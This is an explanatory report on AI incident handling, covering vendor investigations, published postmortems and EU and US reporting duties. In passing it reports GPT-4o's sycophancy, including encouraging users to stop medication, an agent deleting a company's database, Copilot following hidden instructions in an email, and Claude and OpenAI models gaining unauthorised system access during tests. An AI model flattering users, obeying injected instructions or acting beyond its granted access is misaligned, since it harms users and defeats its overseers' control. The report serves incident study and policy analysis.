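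Report counts can mislead because some groups complain more readily than others, and publicity can cause a rush of complaints about a fault that has not become more common. Checking the totals every day also gives the vendor many chances to raise a false alarm. Dai and colleagues describe an earlier statistical method that limits false alarms, but it relies on assumptions about how much reporting rates vary. They knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI, so it is unclear how well the idea would work. A vendor that runs one could also ignore the results.

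### Reproducing the failure

A vendor that takes the report seriously will usually try to reproduce the failure. A language model normally picks each word partly at random from several likely ones, so a rare error can take many runs to reappear. If the insurer's example produces the error in 2% of runs, the vendor needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

The vendor may also have updated the model since the failure. If the new version gives the right answer in many runs, customers may be safe now, but the vendor still doesn't know what caused the error or which old summaries the insurer should recheck. To find out, it needs to run the old version with the same prompt, documents and settings. This test may still miss the fault if the fault was in one group of servers and the test runs on another.

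### Finding the cause

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan sort the possible causes of an incident into three groups:

- *System factors* are choices in design and development that stay the same from one use to the next, such as the training data, the standing prompt, and the code that connects the model to its tools.
- *Contextual factors* are the conditions of a particular use, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or false information.
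- *Cognitive errors* are failures to notice information, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out. Ezell and colleagues use this term only to describe behaviour and do not assume that the system thinks like a person.

One incident can have causes in all three groups. Suppose the insurer's assistant receives an old edition of a policy along with the current one (a contextual factor). Its prompt doesn't specify which to prefer (a system factor), and the assistant summarises the old one even though the dates are on the first page (a cognitive error). The insurer could delete the old edition today, the software vendor could change the prompt, and the model developer could train the model to check dates.

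Investigators need three kinds of information to tell these causes apart. Some of it is too sensitive for an ordinary report, so Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep it and provide it on request.

| Information | What to put in the report | What to keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive parts, such as a tool's output | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times and identifiers |
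| System documentation | Exact model and system version; settings that affect randomness; links to public documents | Records of what changed in each version; details of training |
| Tool details | Each tool's name and version, what it can do and what access it requires | What the agent did with the tool, what the tool returned, and any errors |

The tool details were especially important in the PocketOS deletion because the agent used a token whose owner did not know it could delete data. The logs may also contain the model's written reasoning, which can show a false assumption but does not always match how the model reached its answer.

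Ezell and colleagues lacked this information when they examined the hidden-email flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. They could not determine from public sources whether Copilot mistook the attacker's instructions for the user's or recognised them as suspicious and followed them anyway. Those two errors could need different repairs.

### Choosing a repair

Vendors often limit the damage before they understand the cause. Chen and colleagues found that code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe incidents at Microsoft, but engineers resolved only 7.6% of all the incidents by changing code. Writing and testing new code takes time, so engineers preferred faster options. They used improvised measures in 22.4% of cases and returned to an earlier version in 15.2%. In another 10%, customers or partners made the repair, for example by rewriting their prompts or switching to a more stable model.

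Returning to an earlier version is called a *rollback*. It can work even if nobody knows exactly what is wrong, as long as a recent change caused the fault and the old version still exists. It also removes any improvements from the update, which some customers may want to keep.

A *filter* checks what goes into the model or what comes out. Microsoft's engineers, for example, added code that removes certain invisible characters from users' requests, because attackers could use them to hide instructions. The insurer's vendor could add a check that compares each exclusion in a summary with the policy. But filters can also fail, and in 3.8% of the severe incidents, the main symptom was a content filter that let harmful text through or blocked legitimate requests.

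Changing the system prompt is quick but can affect tasks unrelated to the complaint. Retraining can address the model's behaviour more directly, but it takes longer and can cause new faults. After retraining, the developer has to test the whole model again, including what worked before.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt and then rolled back an update to fix a problem the update had caused. The update had made GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to Dai and colleagues, the model encouraged some users to stop taking their medication.

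OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a *postmortem*, a written account of an incident, its causes and the changes made afterwards. OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, it could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong, and it changed the prompt late that night. On Monday it started a rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes OpenAI's longer-term plans, which included changes to training.

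Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy.

User feedback probably contributed to the problem as well as exposing it. OpenAI had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional training signal, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company suspected that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. A vendor that trains on feedback therefore risks rewarding answers that are popular but wrong. For example, a claims handler might prefer a short, confident summary to one that correctly describes a complicated exclusion.

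Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI acted quickly partly because the failure was easy to share. Funny or alarming examples spread on X, where likes and reposts roughly indicated how many people had the same complaint. Few people would share a screenshot of a more mundane failure, such as a misread plumbing clause.

### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

Three bugs made the answers of Anthropic's Claude models worse in August and September 2025, and the company took a long time to find them. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the bugs to the systems that run the models.

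Starting on August 5, the first bug sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version with a much longer input limit. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Once a user's request went to the wrong server, their follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none.

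On August 25, a wrong setting on some servers began to put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and errors into computer code. At about the same time, a change in how the models selected words exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. This bug sometimes removed the most likely word from the choices. In December 2024, Anthropic had installed a workaround for a related problem, which also hid the compiler bug. It removed the workaround in August because it believed it had fixed the cause of the related problem.

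#### Why Anthropic took so long

Anthropic's tests did not show the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The three bugs also had different symptoms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's traffic change.

The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

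Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic explains in the postmortem, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), that its engineers have limited access to conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. The rules protect an insurer's claim files, but they also keep engineers from seeing the examples they need. A customer that wants the vendor to investigate may therefore have to choose a conversation it can safely share.

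Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous quality checks on the live service, and better tools for investigating reports without weakening privacy. In a comment on a programmers' forum, quoted by InfoQ, Mike Hearn was more struck by an apparent lack of unit tests (automatic checks of small pieces of code). If he was right, ordinary software testing might have caught at least one of the bugs before any customer did.

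#### Customers on cloud platforms

Many businesses use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Only the routing bug affected them, and much less often. It misrouted at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and fewer than 0.0004% on Vertex AI. A customer making 1,000 requests a day would have had about two misrouted each day on Bedrock at the peak, and fewer than one every 250 days on Vertex AI. With so few requests affected, a Bedrock customer's complaint would have been particularly easy to dismiss as noise.

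These customers also waited longer for the full repair. Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4, but the fix was not complete on Vertex AI until September 16 or on Bedrock until September 18, according to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues*. In a status page notice titled *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic described the routing bug as resolved on September 9 and closed the whole incident on September 17. The notice listed only Anthropic's own services as affected, so a Bedrock customer who read it could reasonably have concluded that the bug had never affected Bedrock.

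### A similar case in 2026

In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's April postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, attributed the problems to three changes to the product. The changes also affected two related products but not Anthropic's API, so an application vendor that called the model directly would not have had these problems.

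Anthropic made the first change on March 4, when it lowered the default amount of reasoning after users complained that the model sometimes thought for so long that the product seemed frozen. Other users then complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on April 7. Customers' reports can conflict, so fixing one complaint can cause another.

On March 26, Anthropic introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The bug made Claude Code forgetful and repetitive. Two unrelated experiments made the problem hard to reproduce, and Anthropic's staff took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic later used two of its models to review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

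The last change, on April 16, added a prompt instruction to keep answers short, similar to the hypothetical three-sentence limit in the insurer's assistant. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm, but performance later fell by 3% on one test in a broader set. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

| Fault | Began | Repaired | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o too agreeable | April 24, 2025 | April 27–29 | Changed prompt, then rollback |
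| Claude requests sent to wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4–18 | Corrected routing |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | Rollback |
| Likely words dropped by Claude | August 25–26, 2025 | September 4–12 | Rollback, then a more exact calculation |
| Less reasoning in Claude Code | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | Old default restored |
| Reasoning deleted in Claude Code | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | Corrected code |
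| Answers too short in Claude Code | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | Instruction removed |

None of the repairs in the table required retraining, so the insurer's vendor should check recent changes to prompts, settings and servers before concluding that only the model developer can help.

In both Anthropic cases, overlapping faults produced confusing reports, the company's tests missed the faults at first, and users' examples helped its engineers find the causes. The tests that Anthropic promised in 2025 did not prevent the 2026 problems, perhaps because those tests focused on the servers rather than on Claude Code. After the second case, Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the same version as customers and to test every prompt change more broadly.

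Anthropic gave particular credit to people who used Claude Code's feedback command or posted examples its engineers could reproduce. The command is off by default for customers on cloud platforms, so Anthropic probably received fewer useful reports from them.

### Warning other customers

To warn the right customers, a vendor has to work out who else had the problem. If it kept suitable records, it can search them for the same failure. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed a security incident, Anthropic searched its own test records this way. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*.

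Wrong summaries are harder to search for, because the vendor has to compare each one with the policy. The vendor may be able to give customers only the dates when the fault was active and the model versions that had it. Those dates are more useful to the insurer than a percentage, which doesn't show which claims to reopen.

Customers also need to know about changes before anything goes wrong. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations.

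### Whether the reporter hears back

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft do not appear to publish how often they reply to people who report wrong answers, or how often those replies explain what happened. Response-time promises cover only the first response.

Public complaints show that a vendor's silence can damage trust, though they don't show how common such silence is. Some Claude Code users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints before the April 2026 postmortem, according to Fortune (2026). LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers needed information during the incident, and that a detailed explanation weeks later was not enough. Anthropic could have confirmed earlier that it was investigating, even before it knew the cause.

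Anthropic thanked its users collectively and reset all subscribers' usage limits. This was a reasonable response to thousands of similar complaints, and it also reached people who never complained. Dai and colleagues leave open whether an organisation that finds a problem should also contact the people who reported it. A personal reply is more useful to a business customer than thanks. For example, if the vendor tells the insurer that the old edition of a policy caused the error, the insurer can remove it and look for other old editions in its files.

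## What must be reported under European Union law?

A vendor that ignores a report of a wrong answer usually breaks neither its contract nor the law. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that takes effect in stages, creates stronger duties for a limited group of AI systems. A customer that discovers a serious failure in one of these systems must tell the vendor, and the vendor must investigate and inform the authorities. The customer's duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest.

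### Which systems the duties cover

The duties in Articles 26 and 73 apply to *high-risk* AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who can get a loan. Annex III to the Act lists all these uses. Other systems are high-risk because they affect the safety of a product that needs an outside assessment, such as a medical device or a lift. Annex I lists the laws that govern those products.

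Under the Act, a company that sells an AI system under its own name is the system's "provider". In the insurer's supply chain, that would be the software vendor. Different rules apply to the model developer.

A customer can also become the provider of a high-risk system. If a health insurer started to use an ordinary writing assistant to set people's premiums, it would take over the vendor's legal duties, including reporting. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, would then require the original vendor to tell the insurer about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing. The vendor can avoid these obligations by clearly stating that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, and many vendors will presumably add this to their terms.

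### What the customer has to report

Under Article 26(5), a customer must monitor how a high-risk system works and, where relevant, send the vendor information about its performance. The vendor needs this information because Article 72 requires it to keep collecting and analysing performance data after the sale. The customer's duty could cover ordinary errors, such as a recruitment tool misreading foreign job titles, but "where relevant" leaves the customer a lot of discretion. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on vendors' monitoring plans.

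If a customer has reason to think that the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the vendor or distributor, and the authorities, without undue delay. This duty applies even if no one has been harmed, so it can cover a near miss.

The most urgent duty is to report a *serious incident*, meaning an incident or malfunction that leads to one of four kinds of grave harm. The customer must immediately inform the vendor first, and then the importer or distributor and the *market surveillance authority*, the national body that enforces these rules. This order makes sense because the vendor can often stop the harm sooner than an authority can.

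The Act does not define "immediately". In September 2025, the Commission proposed 24 hours in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*. If the vendor doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the customer must take over the vendor's reporting duties. The draft doesn't specify whether an automatic reply counts as an answer, which matters because OpenAI's and Anthropic's support both start with a chatbot. A customer that takes over these duties would struggle to investigate the system, since the vendor usually holds the prompts and many of the logs.

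The timing is particularly tight for an electricity company, because the deadline for reporting an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure is two days. If the company takes 24 hours to inform the vendor and waits another 24 hours without getting an answer, it has no time left, assuming the two days began when it discovered the incident. The company should therefore contact the authority on the first day, without waiting for the vendor to reply.

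These details could still change. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an overview by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that the Commission had still not published the final version a year later.

### What the vendor has to report

Under Article 73, the vendor must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The vendor must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely. The table shows the longest the vendor may wait, normally counted from when it becomes aware of the incident. The middle column gives some of the tests in the draft guidance.

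| Harm | Interpretation in the draft guidance | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | Includes life-threatening illness, temporary or permanent impairment, and harm that requires a hospital stay | 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Can include the loss of essential records that nobody can reliably restore | 2 days |
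| Breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights | Only significant interference with rights on a large scale | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | For property, damage that makes it unusable for its purpose and exceeds 5% of the purchase price | 15 days |

The deadline is also two days for a *widespread infringement*, which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several member states. Under the draft, the breach must also be a serious incident. A vendor that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

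The draft sets a stricter test for breaches of fundamental rights than the Act, which does not require the breach to be serious or large. The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. But an employer might find only one applicant whom a recruitment tool rejected because of her ethnicity, while the same flaw affects hundreds of applicants at other companies. The vendor can recognise the scale only if employers report single cases.

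The property test is designed for things such as a damaged machine. It doesn't settle whether a purely financial loss counts.

#### Indirect harm

Under the draft guidance, harm can be reportable even if the AI system was only one of its causes, as long as the harm would probably not have occurred in the same form without the system's error. For example, if a system misreads a medical scan and a doctor who relies on it harms the patient by choosing the wrong treatment, the vendor would have to report that harm even though the doctor made the final decision.

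The draft excludes harm that results from "wrong, unexpected use" or from unexpected errors by users. A vendor might cite this exclusion to blame the doctor for trusting its product. That argument seems weak if the vendor sold the product to help doctors read scans, because the vendor should expect some of them to rely on it too much.

The malfunction can be ordinary. The draft's examples include misclassifications, temporary downtime and significant drops in accuracy. An incident is serious only if it leads to harm, so Article 73 does not require anyone to report a near miss, however dangerous the flaw behind it.

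### How the vendor has to investigate

The vendor must investigate a serious incident without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But before it informs the authorities, it may not alter the system during the investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Examples in the draft guidance include updating the software involved, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and changing log files.

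A quick rollback could conflict with this rule because it changes the component under investigation. The vendor can manage this by sending the authority a short initial report and saving the faulty version and its logs before rolling back. Spending a week trying different prompts on the live system before reporting would be harder to reconcile with the rule.

An application vendor may not be able to preserve the model, however, because the developer or platform can withdraw the old version. Article 26(6) will require customers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only the logs they control.

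The vendor largely investigates itself. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that the EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation.

Article 20 of the AI Act will also help customers get a response from vendors. If a high-risk system endangers people's health, safety or rights, the vendor must investigate the causes with any customer that reported the problem. A vendor that corrects or withdraws a system for breaking the Act's rules must also inform the affected customers. The standard terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google contain no similar promise about wrong answers.

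### When these duties apply

In July 2026, the European Union postponed most of the AI Act's high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 26 is in Section 3, so customers' reporting duties start later. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which keeps the Act's general start date.

| Duty | Start date in the Act |
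|---|---|
| Developers of models with systemic risk report serious incidents (Article 55) | 2 August 2025 |
| Vendors of high-risk systems report serious incidents (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 |
| Customers report to vendors about Annex III uses (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| Customers report to vendors about Annex I products (Article 26) | 2 August 2028 |

Two legal trackers also list Article 73 as already in force. The *Article 73* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial guide to the Act, gives the August 2026 date. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems* lists the duty as applying from the same day to providers of AI systems in many Annex I products.

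Article 73 probably has little practical effect yet. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The amended Article 111(2) limits it even more, by exempting systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules start, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts every system on sale today. A vendor that learns of a death should probably report it anyway, because a court might read the Act differently.

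If Article 73 already binds vendors, a vendor must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, but the customer that discovered the incident currently has no duty under the AI Act to tell the vendor.

Some products will remain exempt after 2027. According to the amendment's preamble, the exemption covers a type of system rather than each copy. If a vendor started selling a recruitment tool in 2026, an employer that bought it in 2029 could still be outside the rules, provided the design had not changed significantly. Replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change, while rewording one prompt probably wouldn't. AI vendors tend to change models often, so many may lose the exemption fairly soon. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

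Companies also need to know which authority to contact. In its summer 2026 overview, FPF found that only a limited number of member states, including Ireland and Italy, had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact. Several had not yet appointed authorities.

### What model developers have to report

Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk* to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and it poses systemic risk if its capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no such duty.

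The European Commission published a template for reporting serious AI incidents in November 2025. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. In November 2026, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

A developer can show that it complies with Article 55 by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Commitment 9 of its safety chapter covers serious incidents. The deadlines for a first report resemble those in Article 73, plus a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. Each deadline is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

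Under the commitment, developers should also look for incidents in sources such as news reports, social media and incident databases. They should tell users, companies that build on their models and other outsiders about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the developer or the authorities. A customer could use such a channel without going through the vendor and the platform.

This is the closest EU rules come to giving customers a way to report to the model developer. But it covers only serious incidents, and the code does not require the developer to reply to the customer. To use it, a customer also has to know whose model is in its product.

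### When the model is inside another company's product

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an event involving an AI *system*, but Article 55 regulates *models*. This causes difficulties when one company's model, used in another company's product, contributes to harm.

Suppose a high-risk recruitment tool rejects qualified applicants because the underlying model treats foreign names as a sign of poor language skills. Under the full rules, the employer must inform the tool's vendor, and the vendor must inform the national authority, which passes the report to the Commission. None of these steps includes the model developer, so the Commission's AI Office could learn of a flaw in the model before the company that trained it does.

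If the product is not high-risk, neither the customer nor the vendor has to report anything under Articles 26 and 73. The model developer may still have a duty to report harm under Article 55, but only if its model has systemic risk and the developer learns about the harm. The developer might never learn about it, because the customer and vendor would have no duty to report it.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but that it may not cover future incidents. The break-in happened during OpenAI's own test. A developer is much less likely to recognise its model's part in a failure at an insurer or hospital two or three companies down the supply chain.

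Article 25(4) of the Act is similar to a flow-down clause. It requires the vendor of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the vendor needs to comply with the Act. A vendor can't properly investigate a serious incident without such help, so the agreement should cover access to logs and old model versions. In July 2026, the European Union made breaches of this duty subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. That gives a small vendor a better argument when a large developer refuses to change its standard terms. But the duty starts only when the other postponed rules do, and it doesn't help vendors whose products are not high-risk.

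Reporting is simpler if one company or corporate group makes both the model and the high-risk system. Under the amended Article 75, that company normally reports serious incidents to the AI Office, which informs the national authority. The AI Office also supervises both the model and the system. There are several exceptions, including AI in medical devices and other Annex I products.

### Security flaws and financial companies

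The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product or that a severe security incident has occurred. They must also inform the affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. These rules wouldn't have required Microsoft to warn customers about the 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, because Microsoft said nobody had exploited it.

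From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product to report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. The AI Act has no equally direct duty to report a flaw up the supply chain. It is unclear how often the Cyber Resilience Act's duty will help with AI models, because the Act covers an online service mainly when a product needs it to work and the manufacturer is responsible for its design. An assistant that staff open in a web browser may fall outside the law, and so may a model that the vendor reaches through someone else's cloud platform.

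Banks, insurers and other financial companies must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. They must report major computer-related incidents to their regulator, first notifying it within 24 hours of becoming aware of them. They therefore need facts from their vendors quickly. Under Article 30, their contracts must require vendors to help with incidents related to the service, either for free or at a price agreed in advance.

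If the service supports a critical or important function, which claims handling very likely is, the contract must also set performance targets. It must require the vendor to notify the insurer of developments that could materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels. DORA doesn't require an accuracy target for AI summaries, but the insurer can ask to include one.

DORA also affects reports under the AI Act. If a financial company builds its own high-risk system for credit scoring or for pricing life or health insurance, the draft guidance would limit its Article 73 reports to breaches of fundamental rights, because it already reports other incidents under DORA. This limit would not apply to an outside software vendor unless the vendor was subject to equivalent reporting rules.

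### Whether the insurer has to report its wrong summaries

The insurer's assistant wrongly tells claims handlers that a home policy excludes burst pipes. Annex III lists AI that assesses risks or sets prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The assistant does neither, and home insurance is not on the list. Articles 26 and 73 would therefore not require a report, even after December 2027.

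The refused claims would probably not count as a serious incident either. The burst pipe damaged the house, and the assistant's error only left the owner without money to repair it. The owner could argue that the delay made the damage worse, which might count as indirect harm to property. That would be hard to prove, and it wouldn't make the assistant high-risk.

Small changes to the example lead to different results.

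| Failure | High-risk use? | Grave harm? | Who must report under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant misstates a home policy, and the insurer refuses a valid claim | No | Probably not | Nobody |
| Assistant wrongly says that a health policy excludes an operation, and the patient delays it and becomes gravely ill | Probably not | Yes | Possibly the model developer, if its model has systemic risk and it learns of the harm |
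| Pricing tool infers hereditary conditions from pharmacy purchases and raises many people's health premiums | Yes | Yes | The insurer to the vendor and authority, and the vendor to the authority, once the rules apply to the tool |

The pricing tool resembles an example in the draft guidance, which treats such premiums as a breach of privacy and equality rights. The delayed operation is more troubling, because a patient could be severely harmed while the insurer and its vendor have no duty to report it under Articles 26 and 73. The insurer could still use a direct channel under Commitment 9 if it knew which developer to contact.

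For the burst-pipe errors, the insurer has to rely mainly on its contract. DORA gives the insurer a good reason to insist on an accuracy target and prompt notice when the vendor can't meet it. If the vendor replies that it can't control the model, the insurer can at least require it to rerun the test claims after every model update and report the results.

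## What must be reported under the laws of the United States and other countries?

An American insurer gets even less help from reporting laws than a European one. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require only the developers of the most powerful AI models to report incidents, and only to the government. Business customers may report incidents to the state but don't have to, and developers don't have to warn their customers. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no federal law clearly requires companies to report AI agents that escape their developers' control.

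### State laws on frontier developers

The three state laws cover *frontier developers*, companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. This threshold is ten times the one at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Only a handful of models exceed the state threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The laws apply to developers anywhere if people in these states can use their models.

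The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, lists four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

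A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

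The insurer's assistant is far below this threshold. If the average refused claim were worth $10,000, it would take more than 100,000 wrong refusals to exceed $1 billion, and misreading a policy still wouldn't be one of the three listed actions. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database arguably evaded its user's control, but the loss was surely far below $1 billion. Even a patient's death after a hospital's AI tool gives a doctor bad advice might not count, because the hospital has probably not lost control of the model, though SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control".

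New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

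| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From the start of 2027 |
| Who receives the developer's report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
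| Can a customer report to the state? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must a customer report? | No | No | No |
| Must the developer tell customers? | No | No | No |

The details of New York's law come from three summaries. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the new office, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the 24-hour rule, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes the public's right to report.

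#### What a customer can do under these laws

Customers can file reports because all three states accept them from any "member of the public". A company presumably counts as one, and if it doesn't, an employee could file instead. California and Illinois must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Neither state has to forward a customer's report to the developer.

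A customer that discovers a catastrophic failure should therefore tell the developer as well. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. A well-documented report from a customer might be enough to start it.

California and Illinois also require developers to publish a way to contact them whenever they release a new frontier model. As under the EU's code of practice, the developer doesn't have to reply. However, if an employee who works on critical safety risks anonymously reports a serious danger through a large developer's internal process, SB 53 requires the developer to give that employee monthly updates on its investigation.

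Customers can't rely on the state to warn them either. California and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Both will publish anonymised summaries, starting in January 2027 in California and by January 2029 in Illinois. But if a summary leaves out the developer's name, an insurer can't tell from it whether to worry about its own assistant. If a large developer fails to report, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Customers can't sue under the reporting rules in California or New York.

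### Colorado's notices to deployers

Colorado regulates more ordinary uses of AI. Its 2024 AI law would have required a developer that received a credible report of discrimination from a deployer, such as a business customer, to warn the attorney general and its other known deployers within 90 days. The state repealed that law before it took effect.

Under the replacement, signed in May 2026, notices still go only from developers to deployers. The law covers technology that materially influences decisions about people's education, jobs, housing, finances, insurance, health care or public services. From January 1, 2027, developers must give deployers documentation that includes the product's known limitations and notify them of material updates, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The summary mentions no duty for deployers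 to report failures to developers. A lawsuit by x.AI could delay the start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

The May 6 version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) treats a change to the model or its default settings as a material update if the developer should know that the change is likely to affect the results. The House amended the bill after that version and before it passed. Under the May 6 version, the developer must give notice "within a reasonable time", which doesn't clearly mean in advance. It must also tell deployers about changes to the product's limitations. If one insurer's report led a vendor to add "may confuse water damage exclusions" to its list of limitations, the vendor would have to tell its other deployers too.

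The bill might not cover the claims assistant, however. The May 6 version includes insurance claims but exempts some tools that only summarise information for a person to review. The insurer could argue that "this policy excludes burst pipes" is a conclusion that affects the decision, not just a summary. The model developer is more likely to be exempt, because the bill excludes suppliers that don't know their component is part of a covered product. The vendor could then have to notify the insurer of a model update that the developer didn't have to announce.

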